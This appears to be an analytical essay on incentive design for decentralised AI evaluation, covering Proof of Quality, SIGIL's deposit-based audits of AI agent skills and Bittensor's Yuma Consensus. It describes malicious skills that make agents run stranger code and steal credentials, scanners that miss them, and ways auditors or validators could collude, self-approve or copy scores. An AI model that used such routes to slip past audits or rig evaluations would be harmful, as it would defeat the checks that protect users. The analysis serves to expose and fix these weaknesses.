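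Just lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would have helped in this experiment. After 100 rounds, DeBERTa's weight would have fallen to about 0.53, while the best evaluator's would have risen to 1.8. But a stricter threshold only identifies the outlier, so if most of the evaluators had scored answers backwards, it would have cut the weight of the good ones. It would also barely distinguish good evaluators from mediocre ones. One evaluator had a correlation of only 0.392, but its average deviation was 0.101, hardly more than the best evaluator's 0.090.

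### What older methods require besides agreement

Statisticians have long known how to learn something about reliability from agreement alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied medical records in which observers make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It then uses these error rates to recalculate how probable each possible true answer is, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

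Suppose three evaluators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and good and bad answers are equally common. The first calls an answer good and the other two call it bad. The first verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while the other two together divide them by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the answer is good, even though the majority called it bad.

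The method can even use an evaluator that is usually wrong. If an evaluator is right only 10% of the time, a "bad" verdict from it is strong evidence that the answer is good. A trust weight that cannot go below zero can at most remove such an evaluator's influence. Proof of Quality would have to sort its scores into categories such as good and bad before using the standard version of the method.

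All this depends on assumptions that agreement cannot confirm. If every evaluator's accuracy were reversed, for example from 90% to 10%, and every true answer were reversed too, the evaluators would produce the same verdicts. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions that rule out the reversed case for yes-or-no questions: every evaluator is right at least half the time, one particular evaluator is, or the evaluators' average accuracy is at least 50%. One evaluator known to be right more than half the time is enough to tell the two cases apart, but that knowledge has to come from something other than agreement.

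*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies independence as the model's key assumption. For a given true answer, one evaluator's mistake must not make another's more likely. LLM judges often violate this, as Zhou's and Kohli's experiments showed. Three copies of one flawed judge would always agree, so the method would rate them as very accurate and an honest dissenter as less so.

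The repeated calculation can also settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, find a better starting point by dividing the evaluators into three groups and analysing how the groups' answers coincide. They prove that the resulting estimates are close to the best possible if, among other conditions, each group on average favours the correct answer over any particular wrong one. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that a plain majority vote is more robust when the model's assumptions fail. That fits the Proof of Quality results, where the simple median did well and the elaborate trust weights added nothing.

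EigenTrust, a 2003 reputation system for file-sharing networks, also gives more weight to the opinions of trusted raters. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina have each computer rate the others by its number of satisfactory downloads from them minus unsatisfactory ones. The system sets negative ratings to zero and scales each computer's ratings to add up to 1, so that nobody gains influence by giving huge scores. It then repeatedly recalculates each computer's trust as the sum of the ratings it received, each multiplied by the rater's own trust.

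A group of cheats could exploit this by rating only each other. Suppose honest computers mistakenly give 10% of their trust to such a group, which gives none back. The honest share then shrinks by a tenth in each recalculation, and the group eventually holds all the trust. Kamvar and colleagues therefore redirect a fixed fraction of trust in every step to a few computers that everyone trusts from the start, such as those of the network's designers. If this fraction is 20%, the honest computers' share *h* satisfies

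*h* = 0.8 × 0.9*h* + 0.2

and settles at 71%. Kamvar and colleagues call these pre-trusted computers essential and warn that none of them may belong to a group of cheats.

In simulations where up to 70% of the computers acted maliciously without coordinating, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads to about 10% of the total, and most of these came from honest users' mistakes. The simulations assume the network calculates trust correctly. The network settles conflicting calculations by majority vote, so a coordinated group with more than 40% of the computers could falsify the results.

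EigenTrust has two sources of information that the trust weights in Proof of Quality lack. Users find out whether a downloaded file works, so their ratings don't just measure agreement with other raters. The calculation also relies on pre-trusted computers, whose influence a group of cheats cannot remove through its own ratings.

### What the follow-up papers changed

In March 2026, the same group examined the scores that go into the consensus. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines several signals into one score for each answer, including its format, its similarity in meaning to the reference, and how closely the evaluators agree on it. Agreement was misleading, as its correlation with the word-overlap measure was −0.384 overall, −0.553 on questions and 0.188 on summaries.

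Dropping agreement and another misleading signal, meant to measure how well the answer fits the question, raised the combined score's correlation from 0.513 to 0.760, only slightly above the best single evaluator's 0.754. Tian and colleagues chose which signals to drop using the same 2,000 answers, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. They conclude that trust weighting cannot fully correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

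The earlier evaluators compared each answer with a reference, but a live network has no reference answers for its users' questions. *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, June 2026) therefore trains three small judges that use only the question and the answer. On 300 new examples, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.747 with the word-overlap measure. The correlation was high on questions (0.830) and low on summaries (0.199), although word overlap is itself a poor guide to the quality of a summary. The judges learned from scores given by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so they may miss the same flaws it does.

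The June paper also tests the proposal to check some answers against better evidence, but it weights the signals in the combined score instead of the evaluators. One method raised a signal's weight whenever the signal agreed with the target score. It drove every weight to the maximum of 5, even when a reference-based score replaced the consensus as the target in 10% of rounds. Another method used reference-based scores in 5% of rounds, about 250 out of 5,000, and adjusted the weights to predict those scores with less error. It raised the weight of similarity in meaning from 1 to 4.7 and cut the weight of agreement to 0.25. A small amount of outside evidence was therefore enough to separate good signals from bad ones, but only when the update used the size of the errors instead of how often a signal came close.

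This test provides little evidence about the newly trained judge. Its weight ended at 0.601, the same as the weights of two unrelated signals, which suggests that all three returned a constant value in the simulation.

The better weights also lowered the average pay of the machines that produce answers, from 0.533 to 0.519. Tian and colleagues explain that pay still follows the consensus, so moving the weights towards the truth can reduce pay. The fall may be harmless, since correcting inflated scores would also lower pay. But evaluators' pay also depends on closeness to the consensus, so an evaluator that is right when the others are wrong still loses money.

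## Deposits and reputation for auditors of AI skills: SIGIL

In Proof of Quality, an evaluator that disagrees with the group loses a little pay. SIGIL, a registry for AI skills that Shen and colleagues proposed in 2026, also takes part of the evaluator's deposit. Unlike Proof of Quality, SIGIL imposes a second penalty if an approved skill later turns out to be malicious.

### What a skill is and who checks it

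A skill is a folder of files that teaches an AI agent to do a task. Anthropic, which created the format, describes a skill for PDF documents in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The skill's main file, SKILL.md, has a name, a short description and instructions. Another file explains how to fill in forms, and a small program extracts a form's fields. According to Agent Skills, the format's website, an agent at first reads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled programs if necessary.

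The agent therefore takes instructions from a stranger and may run the stranger's code with access to the user's files and accounts. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others, starting with every bundled file. That is a lot of work for someone who only wants to fill in a form, so registries run automated auditors.

These auditors miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a new detector that flagged 620 skills in a large collection from seven registries, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious. Three of the registries already scanned their skills but still contained 262 unreported malicious ones. The damage can be large by the time someone notices. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials.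 One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times.

Auditors also disagree. ClawHub now runs three scanners on each skill. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a static analyser searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which is partly an LLM, assesses what the instructions would allow an agent to do. Another LLM, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then weighs their findings with other information and gives the verdict. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 53% of them, but all three flagged only 0.7%. Of the flagged skills, 82% had a flag from just one scanner. Koc and colleagues attribute this mainly to the scanners examining different things, so a lone flag isn't necessarily a mistake.

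### From submission to verdict

A developer submits a skill to SIGIL with a list of the tools and data it needs. The registry hashes the content together with the developer's identity, the previous version and the time to create an identifier that no altered copy can share. Auditors claim the job by putting down an extra deposit, and the audit starts once at least five have joined. They can use any method, such as pattern matching, an LLM or a test run in an isolated environment. Each returns a signed vote of "safe", "unsafe" or "abstain", with its findings and a confidence score.

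Votes count in proportion to reputation, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and starts at 100. The safety score is

(total reputation of auditors voting "safe") / (total reputation of auditors who did not abstain)

and the registry approves the skill if the score is at least 0.6. Suppose auditors with reputations of 800, 100 and 100 vote "safe" and two with 700 and 300 vote "unsafe". The score is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, so the registry rejects the skill although three of the five approved it.

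The size of an auditor's deposit does not affect how much its vote counts. Shen and colleagues left it out because a rich attacker could otherwise control the verdicts without any record of good work. The deposit only makes entry costly and provides money that can be slashed.

For each approved skill, the registry stores the content or its hash, the list of permissions, and a report of who audited it and what they found. As with certificate logs, nobody can change this record without detection. Each time an agent requests a skill, a program called the loader recomputes the hash and refuses any copy that doesn't match. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the loader blocked all 250 altered copies. A developer who wants to add code later has to submit a new version for another audit. When Shen and colleagues submitted the altered copies this way, the auditors rejected 95.1% of them.

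### Rewards, slashes and reputation

The developer pays in advance for the audit. The base reward for each auditor is a fixed amount plus an addition for longer skills. When the audit closes, an auditor whose vote matches the consensus verdict receives, apart from a protocol fee,

base reward × reputation / 1,000

while an auditor whose vote differs loses twice the base reward, whatever its reputation. The slash is the same for large and small deposits, so auditors can't reduce it by staking only the minimum. An auditor whose deposit falls below the minimum has to top it up before it can work again.

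When a skill is approved, each auditor who voted "safe" gains 15 reputation points if it gets through a monitoring period without an incident and loses 30 if it proves malicious. An attacker therefore can't make up for one bad approval with one easy, correct vote on a harmless skill. Reputation is also multiplied by 0.995 each period, which would halve an inactive auditor's score in about 138 periods.

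Anyone with evidence against an approved skill can request a second audit. If that audit reverses the verdict, each auditor who voted "safe" loses twice the base reward. The requester gets 30% of this money, the auditors who voted "unsafe" share 40% and gain reputation, and the registry's treasury keeps 30%. If the second audit confirms the verdict, the requester pays for the audit.

Shen and colleagues chose the size of the slash by simulation. When the slash was 1.5 times the base reward, auditors who were right only 65% of the time still made money. The researchers recommend a slash of two to three times the base reward.

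### How accurate a newcomer has to be

Shen and colleagues don't calculate the accuracy an auditor needs at each level of reputation, but it follows from their rules. Take the base reward as one unit and ignore the fee. An auditor with reputation *r* gains *r*/1,000 units when it agrees with the verdict and loses 2 when it doesn't, so it breaks even if its rate of agreement is

2 / (2 + *r*/1,000)

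| Reputation | Reward for agreeing | Agreeing votes needed to pay for one slash | Break-even rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (newcomer) | 0.10 | 20 | 95.2% |
| 300 | 0.30 | 7 | 87.0% |
| 500 | 0.50 | 4 | 80.0% |
| 750 | 0.75 | 3 | 72.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2 | 66.7% |

This is a version of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, and it discourages auditors from escaping a bad record by opening a new account. A good auditor can bear the dues. An auditor that agrees with the verdict 90% of the time loses an average of 0.11 units per vote at first and breaks even at a reputation of 222. If it gains an average of 10.5 reputation points per vote, it reaches that level after about 12 votes, having lost about 0.7 units in total. In practice it will take longer and cost more, because the points arrive only after the monitoring period.

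*TRUST* combines deposits and reputation differently. It keeps the reward constant and slashes an incorrect vote only with probability

*p*(min) + (*p*(max) − *p*(min))(1 − *r*)

where *r* runs from 0 to 1. With illustrative limits of 10% and 50%, an auditor at 0.1 faces a 46% chance of a slash for each wrong vote and one at 0.9 faces 14%. This is gentler on honest mistakes. But it also means that an auditor with an excellent record, whose vote is worth the most to an attacker, risks the least by selling it. In SIGIL, such an auditor risks the full slash if it ends up on the losing side.

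An earlier version of *TRUST* applies these incentives only to people because it assumes that LLM votes are verifiable and therefore always correct. But a reproducible vote can still be wrong. SIGIL holds auditors responsible for their votes, whatever tool produced them.

### When the correct auditors lose money

Suppose five auditors with full reputation examine a malicious skill, and three of them vote "safe". The safety score is exactly 0.6, so the registry approves the skill. The two auditors who were right each lose 2 units immediately. The figures below again follow from the rules and are not results that Shen and colleagues report.

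If somebody later proves that the skill is malicious, the three other auditors lose 2 units each, or 6 in total. The two dissenters share 40% of this, so each gets back 1.2 units and ends up 0.8 down. The three who were wrong had each earned 1 unit before losing 2, so each ends up 1 down. Being right was therefore worth only 0.2 units more than being wrong.

| Votes | Collected from the approvers | Each dissenter gets back | Each dissenter's final result |
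|---|---|---|---|
| 4 "safe", 1 "unsafe" | 8 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| 3 "safe", 2 "unsafe" | 6 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 "safe" with high reputation, 3 "unsafe" with low | 4 | 0.53 | −1.47 |

A lone dissenter profits, but dissenters do worse as more auditors join them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that dissenters may not recover their whole loss, but say the reputation bonus helps make up for it. They limit the dissenters' share so that nobody holds back evidence to wait for a larger payout.

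The evidence may also never arrive. Consider an auditor with full reputation who has found malicious code but expects three others to approve the skill and one to reject it. If *q* is the probability that someone later proves the skill malicious, the expected return is −2 + 1.2*q* for dissenting and 1 − 2*q* for going along with the majority. Dissent pays better only if *q* exceeds 94%. For a newcomer, who gives up a much smaller reward, the threshold is 66%. If abstaining costs nothing, it always beats a dissent like this one, which loses at least 0.8 units. Reputation points create the opposite incentive, but in money terms the auditors with the best records have the strongest reason to stay quiet.

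Tests of real scanners suggest that such splits would be common. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 were flagged by just one scanner and 1,629 by just two. If these scanners were SIGIL auditors with equal reputations, the registry would approve all 7,661 skills flagged by only one or two scanners and slash every scanner that had flagged them.

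Most of those slashes might be deserved. Holzbauer and colleagues sampled 2,887 skills that two scanners had flagged and had an LLM check whether each fitted the software project it came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two people examined 18 of the projects and judged them all harmless. This suggests that a lone flag is usually a false alarm, though it isn't proof, because an attacker can build a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill.

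The results differ for the 206 skills in Koc and colleagues' data that ClawHub judged malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them, the static analyser 26 and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no flag at all. The scanners thus raised 190 flags on 156 skills, so at least 122 of those skills had only one flag. A majority vote among the three scanners would have approved at least 172 of the 206, and for most of the flagged skills, slashing the minority would have penalised the only scanner that raised a flag. ClawHub's verdicts came from an LLM that was given the scanners' findings, so they are not independent proof of malice either.

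Some other systems don't allow a majority to slash anyone. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) describes a storage network in which participants check that others still hold the data they are paid to store. Votes affect participants' rewards, but only direct evidence from an inspection can lead to slashing, so a majority can't take the deposits of a minority that behaved correctly. This is easier for storage, because a machine either can or can't produce the data. There may be no comparable proof that a skill is malicious until it has done harm.

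### What the equilibrium proof assumes

Shen and colleagues prove that honest auditing is the only equilibrium in a model of one audit, so in any other situation someone would gain by changing their own behaviour. A developer submits either a harmless or a malicious skill, and one auditor votes either truthfully or falsely. A truthful vote earns the reward. A false vote costs the auditor the slash, which the model assumes is larger than the bribe.

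The model also assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully, so the verdict is always correct and agreeing with the majority is the same as telling the truth. If the other auditors approved everything, the same payments would reward approval and penalise an honest objection. The proof shows that honesty is the best response when the other auditors are honest, but it doesn't rule out a second equilibrium in which everyone is careless.

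The assumption about bribes is doubtful too. The slash depends on the skill's length, but the value of a bribe depends on what the attacker can steal. An attacker who bribes three of five equal auditors also decides the verdict, so the three collect their rewards and lose nothing unless evidence emerges later.

A developer may not even need to bribe anyone. Auditors claim jobs themselves, so unless the registry restricts who can claim one, a developer could fill all five places with new accounts and approve its own skill. The registry would then pay 0.5 units to these accounts and refund the rest of the audit budget to the developer, less the protocol fee. Shen and colleagues argue that a group of new accounts can't profit, since each earns at most 0.1 units for agreeing and loses 2 for disagreeing, but the accounts lose only if they are outvoted.

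The model also leaves out the cost of doing an audit. *CountChain* (2024) analyses this problem for a network whose members look for evidence that a claim is true. If nobody else looks, a member's best choice is to do nothing and vote "false". Looking is worthwhile only if the others also look and the effort is small compared with the chance of finding something.

SIGIL pays the same for a vote whatever method the auditor used. In Shen and colleagues' tests, pattern matching used no LLM tokens, while the most expensive method used about 419,000 per skill, or 56 cents' worth of a $20 subscription. An auditor could save even more by approving every skill unread. On ClawHub, 0.3% of skills are malicious. At that rate, if the committee's verdicts are correct, this auditor agrees with them 99.7% of the time and makes a profit of about 94 units per 1,000 votes, even at a newcomer's pay. The strategy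 is profitable only when unsafe verdicts are rare. If the committee also rejected the 38% of skills that ClawHub calls merely "suspicious", the auditor would lose money.

### The simulation over 600 rounds

Shen and colleagues also simulated 20 auditors over 600 rounds, with five chosen at random for each audit. Each auditor started with 100 credits and a reputation of 100. A correct vote earned 0.56 credits and an incorrect one lost 1.12.

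| Type of auditor | Final credits | Final reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 189 | 745 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 148 | 327 |
| Malicious, correct 30% of the time | 0 | 6 |
| Malicious in half of its votes | 35 | 12 |

The results separate honest from malicious auditors clearly, but the simulation paid everyone as if they had a reputation of 1,000. Under SIGIL's actual rule, pay rises with reputation. An auditor chosen for a quarter of the rounds that is right with probability *a* gains 0.25 × (15*a* − 30(1 − *a*)) points per round on average and loses 0.5% of its reputation to decay. Its reputation therefore levels off at

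2,250*a* − 1,500

which is 750 for an auditor that is always right and 300 for one that is right 80% of the time. The reported figures of 745 and 327 fit this well. At a reputation of 300, however, an auditor needs to be right 87% of the time to break even. With pay scaled by reputation, the 80% auditor would finish with about 82 credits instead of 148, less than it started with. The auditor that is always right would finish with about 146.

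In these conditions, an auditor has to be right about 84% of the time to make money in the long run, compared with two thirds of the time at full reputation. Auditors who work more often keep more of their reputation, so they can profit with lower accuracy.

A separate simulation tested how well the low starting reputation protects against attackers. With malicious auditors making up 40% of the pool, 0.84% of malicious skills got through, close to the 0.4⁵ ≈ 1% chance that all five places go to malicious auditors. Malicious newcomers need all five places because four of them have a combined weight of 400, against 1,000 for one established auditor.

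The protection disappears if the attackers have first built up a reputation. Their votes then carry the same weight as other auditors' votes, so they need only three of the five places, and they have a 32% chance of getting them. In the 600-round simulation, an auditor that always votes correctly raises its reputation from 100 to 500 points in about 190 rounds, or 48 votes, and SIGIL pays it for each vote. Having to build a good record therefore delays an attack without making it much more expensive.

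### What the 97.6% accuracy measures

Shen and colleagues report that the audit committee is 97.6% accurate. They measured this with a fixed panel of six methods, each with one vote, that approved a skill if at least four methods called it safe. Auditors on a live committee choose their own methods, have unequal reputations and may all use the same popular model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the figure doesn't directly estimate a live committee's accuracy. An open registry also can't easily keep out auditors of average quality, and they estimate that adding a seventh method of average quality to the panel would lower its accuracy to 95.1% and raise the share of harmless skills it rejects from 4.5% to 15.4%.

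The test set contained 779 malicious and 300 harmless skills, so 72% were malicious. The panel missed 1.5% of the malicious ones. The best single method, SkillScan, missed 5.7% but rejected no harmless skills, for an accuracy of 96.0%. The panel looks better on this set, but real registries contain a far larger share of harmless skills.

Suppose the 206 skills on ClawHub with a "malicious" verdict were the only dangerous ones among the 67,453, and the error rates stayed the same. The panel would catch 203 of them and reject about 3,040 harmless skills, or 15 for every malicious one. SkillScan would catch 194. It rejected none of 300 harmless skills, but its true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as about 1%, so it might reject up to about 670 harmless skills here. The better choice depends on how much harm would come from the nine more malicious skills that SkillScan would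 miss.

Another difficulty is that Shen and colleagues based the labels on automated scans, metadata and manual review. If a scanner's mistake ended up in the labels, any audit method that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. They cite a study by the security company Snyk for the scans. Snyk announced 1,467 malicious payloads, and its *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 skills that its staff manually confirmed as highly malicious, although they didn't have time to check everything their detectors flagged.

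*MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 81% of 703 malicious skills found in the wild came from two accounts, so these skills are also less varied than their number suggests. VirusTotal caught 88% of them but only 22% of a broader set of 3,944 malicious skills. An auditor could therefore build an excellent reputation during one large campaign with a method that fails against the next one.

### What later evidence adds and what it misses

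SIGIL can penalise auditors for a shared mistake when later evidence reveals it. If a committee with full reputation unanimously approves a malicious skill, each member earns 1 unit at once and loses 2 if someone exposes the skill. Approval is therefore unprofitable on average if the chance of exposure is above 50%. For newcomers, who earn only 0.1 units, the threshold is 5%.

A recent case shows how long this can take. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes TrojanPony, a campaign that had been spreading copies of popular skills since July 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), AIR Security published its findings on 26 November and counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware. One malicious skill was still on skills.sh, where three separate security audits had passed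 it.

In SIGIL, three auditors who approved such a skill in July would have received their rewards that month. With a 30-day monitoring period, they would also have gained 15 reputation points each in August and voted with more weight until November. A five-month period would have prevented this, but newcomers would have to wait that long for their first points. The absence of an incident is also weak evidence that a skill is safe, since a password stealer is designed to go unnoticed.

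Evidence of this kind can reveal only wrongful approvals. If the committee rejects a harmless skill, nobody installs it, so no later event shows that the auditors who voted "safe" were right, and they don't get their money back. These auditors may have been the majority. With seven equally weighted auditors, four "safe" votes give a score of 0.57, and the registry rejects the skill. If that decision counts as the consensus verdict, the four lose 2 units each. This gives auditors an incentive to reject anything doubtful, which Sun and colleagues warn about.

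The evidence also has to convince the auditors in a second audit. If they use the same models as the first auditors, they may repeat the mistake, and the person who reported the skill then has to pay the cost. An incident on a user's computer is an outside check, but in SIGIL it leads to a penalty only after other auditors accept it.

Finally, auditors need to keep money at stake, because one that has withdrawn most of its deposit can no longer pay for its earlier mistakes. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) deals with a related problem for operators who run AI models on other people's behalf. When a slash takes a percentage of the stake, each slash makes the next one smaller, so the design raises the percentage for operators with a suspicious public record. It assumes that checks never flag an honest operator, which is reasonable when a check repeats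 a computation. But auditors of skills make honest mistakes, so the same rule would gradually increase the penalties on anyone who takes difficult cases.

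## Live networks where evaluators hold a deposit: Bittensor, GenLayer and Dria

SIGIL's payoffs come from simulations, with no real money at risk. Bittensor has paid evaluators in tradable tokens for several years, and by 2025 these tokens had a total market value of about $2.12 billion. GenLayer and Dria are smaller projects in which language models judge answers and the models' operators put down deposits.

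### How Bittensor turns scores into income

Bittensor is a blockchain network with its own token, TAO. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes it as a collection of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, translating text or storing files. A subnet's creator defines the work and how to score it. Validators, the network's evaluators, send tasks to miners and score the results. Miners and validators each get 41% of the new tokens that go to a subnet, and the creator gets 18%. Other owners of TAO, called delegators, can add their tokens to a validator's stake and receive part of its income.

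Validators score miners on their own computers and send the blockchain only a list of shares, which add up to 1 across the miners in the subnet. The blockchain cannot check whether a validator tested the miners or made the numbers up.

Every 360 blocks, a program called Yuma Consensus combines the lists. For each miner, it calculates a benchmark, which is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. This is a median weighted by stake. The program then lowers any score above the benchmark to match it, a step known as clipping. The table shows this for one miner and three validators.

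| Validator | Share of stake | Score | Score after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 25% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Validators with 60% of the stake gave at least 0.3, but only C, with 25%, gave more, so the benchmark is 0.3. The miner's combined score is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26. If C's 0.9 were not clipped to 0.3, the combined score would be 0.41. Miners receive tokens in proportion to their combined scores, so if C secretly owns this miner, C gains no extra tokens by raising its score from 0.3 to 0.9.

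Clipping limits only high scores. If C tried to harm the miner by scoring it 0, the benchmark would fall to 0.2 and the combined score to 0.15. A validator with a quarter of the stake can therefore cut this miner's score by more than 40%, even though it can't raise the score above 0.26.

Validators earn their 41% through bonds. A bond is a claim on part of a particular miner's success, and it grows when a validator gives that miner a high score that other validators support. Bonds adjust gradually. At an illustrative rate of a tenth per round, a validator that starts backing a miner has 41% of its full bond after 5 rounds and 79% after 15. If two validators have equal stakes and give identical scores, the one that started ten rounds earlier can therefore earn almost twice as much from the miner. This advantage fades, and after another 25 rounds the later validator has 96% of its full bond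 and the earlier one has 99%.

Bonds are meant to reward validators for finding good miners before others do. But if bonds count only the part of a score that remains after clipping, a validator earns nothing for spotting a good miner while validators holding most of the stake still score that miner at zero. Validators would then benefit from being early only if they are among the first members of what becomes the majority.

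### What a validator can lose

Lui and Sun describe Yuma Consensus as resistant to collusion by validators with up to half of the stake. Above that, the rules favour the colluders. Suppose validators with 51% of the stake give a score of 1 to a miner they own and 0 to all the others. The benchmark is then 1 for their miner and 0 for every other miner, because the remaining 49% of the stake isn't enough to support a higher score. Their miner receives all of the miners' tokens. Once old bonds have faded, the honest validators have no bonds in any miner that earns tokens, so the colluders also receive all of the validators' share. The two shares make up 82% of the subnet's new tokens.

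None of the penalties Lui and Sun describe takes away a validator's own stake. A validator whose scores are far from the benchmark earns less and may lose delegators. Stake on Bittensor works more like a shareholding, which brings votes and dividends, than like a deposit in SIGIL, which an auditor can lose and which gives its vote no extra weight.

Without slashing, a dishonest validator risks its future income and the value of its tokens. The second risk is a weak deterrent. At the 2025 valuation, an owner of 1% of all TAO had about $21 million in tokens. If its false scores caused a scandal that lowered the price by 1%, it would lose $212,000 and other owners would bear the other 99% of the damage. Any fraud worth more than $212,000 would still pay. A validator that votes mostly with delegators' tokens would lose even less of its own money.

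### Copying other validators' scores

A validator can also earn income without evaluating anything. Last round's scores are public, so it can submit the old benchmark as its own score. Bittensor calls these scores weights, so the practice is known as weight copying. In the example, a copier would give the miner 0.3 and lose nothing to clipping, while validator C, which may have tested the miner most carefully, loses two thirds of its score. A copier also saves the cost of testing and can pass some of the savings on to delegators, which attracts more stake.

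Lui and Sun suggest discouraging score copying by tying more of a validator's pay to "validator trust", Bittensor's measure of how closely the validator's scores match the median. That seems more likely to encourage copying, because copied scores match the median very well.

Copying makes the benchmark slow to respond to changes in quality. If copiers with a share *c* of the stake repeat the old benchmark, then everyone who wants to change it has to come from the remaining stake, and they need a share of it equal to

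0.5 / (1 − *c*)

If copiers hold 30% of the stake, 71% of the independent stake has to agree to change the benchmark. If copiers hold 40%, that share rises to 83%. Once they hold more than half, they set the benchmark themselves and keep copying it, no matter how the miners' work changes.

Bittensor counters score copying with commit-and-reveal, in which a validator first publishes a sealed version of its scores and discloses the scores later. One way to seal them is to combine them with a long random number and publish a hash of the result. When the validator discloses the scores and the number, anyone can check them against the hash. If the hash covered only the scores, a copier could hash likely lists of scores until one matched.

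A copier then has only older scores to copy, and it loses more when the miners' relative quality changes quickly. Suppose the last disclosed benchmark gave three miners 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the benchmark is now 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22, a copier keeps 98% of its total score after clipping. If the ranking has reversed to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it keeps 70%. Commit-and-reveal therefore protects a subnet much better when miners constantly overtake each other than when the same miners always lead.

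A longer delay makes copied scores more outdated, but it also makes miners who have improved wait longer for better pay, because scores can't count while they are secret. No delay stops operators from sharing their scores privately, or one operator from submitting the same scores through several validators.

### What two years of data show

Lui and Sun collected about 6.7 million daily records of stake, income and performance measures for 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and the share was below 50% in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets together held a majority of the stake. In such a subnet with 2,000 wallets, fewer than 20 could carry out the takeover described above.

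These percentages partly reflect the large number of miners, who can earn tokens without much stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares, gives a better idea of the effective number of evaluators. If *n* validators have equal stakes, the index is 1/*n*. The median for validators was 0.06, equivalent to about 17 validators with equal stakes, and the most concentrated subnet had an index of 0.47, equivalent to about two. The number of independent operators may be lower, because one person can own several wallets. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

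To find out whether pay follows quality, Lui and Sun calculated correlations within each subnet. The table gives the typical ranges.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun present strong evidence on concentration, but their data don't fully support their conclusion that stake drives rewards far more than quality does. They measure performance by agreement. For validators, this means closeness to the median, which a validator can achieve by copying others without doing any work. For miners, it means "trust", which reflects how far validators agree about them. If every validator considers a miner mediocre, that miner can correctly have high trust and low pay.

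The strong link between validators' stake and income is also unsurprising, because Bittensor pays dividends on stake. Income per staked token would be a better test of whether careful validators earn more. For miners, high income may lead to large stakes rather than the reverse. Lui and Sun say that miners' pay depends on their scores, so a successful miner who leaves the earnings staked will end up with a large stake. They did not check the miners' work against an outside standard, so they cannot show whether Bittensor pays for good work or for whatever the largest validators like. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company.

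They propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile in its subnet, so that more wallets would have to collude to reach a majority. This works in their data, but the data come from a time without a cap, when large holders had no reason to split their tokens across wallets. An operator with ten times the permitted stake could avoid the cap by using ten wallets.

The data end just before 13 February 2025, when Bittensor stopped letting its 64 largest validators decide how many new tokens each subnet receives and began to base this on stake across the network. Lui and Sun expect the change to affect concentration, so their figures may no longer apply. Magableh (2026), in *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value*, still describes the clipping rule in the same way and warns that a coalition with half of the stake can produce false rankings.

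Magableh also shows how a subnet could add outside checks. In this design, miners estimate the probability that something will go wrong within 24 hours, such as a sharp fall in a token's price. The main part of a miner's penalty is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the penalty if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Magableh has run the software only on a Bittensor test network and has not yet measured this penalty in use. Yuma Consensus would still compare validators only with each other, so a majority could ignore the outcomes. But the outcomes would be public, so anyone could recalculate the scores and expose a majority that did this.

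### Questions without a mechanical answer: GenLayer

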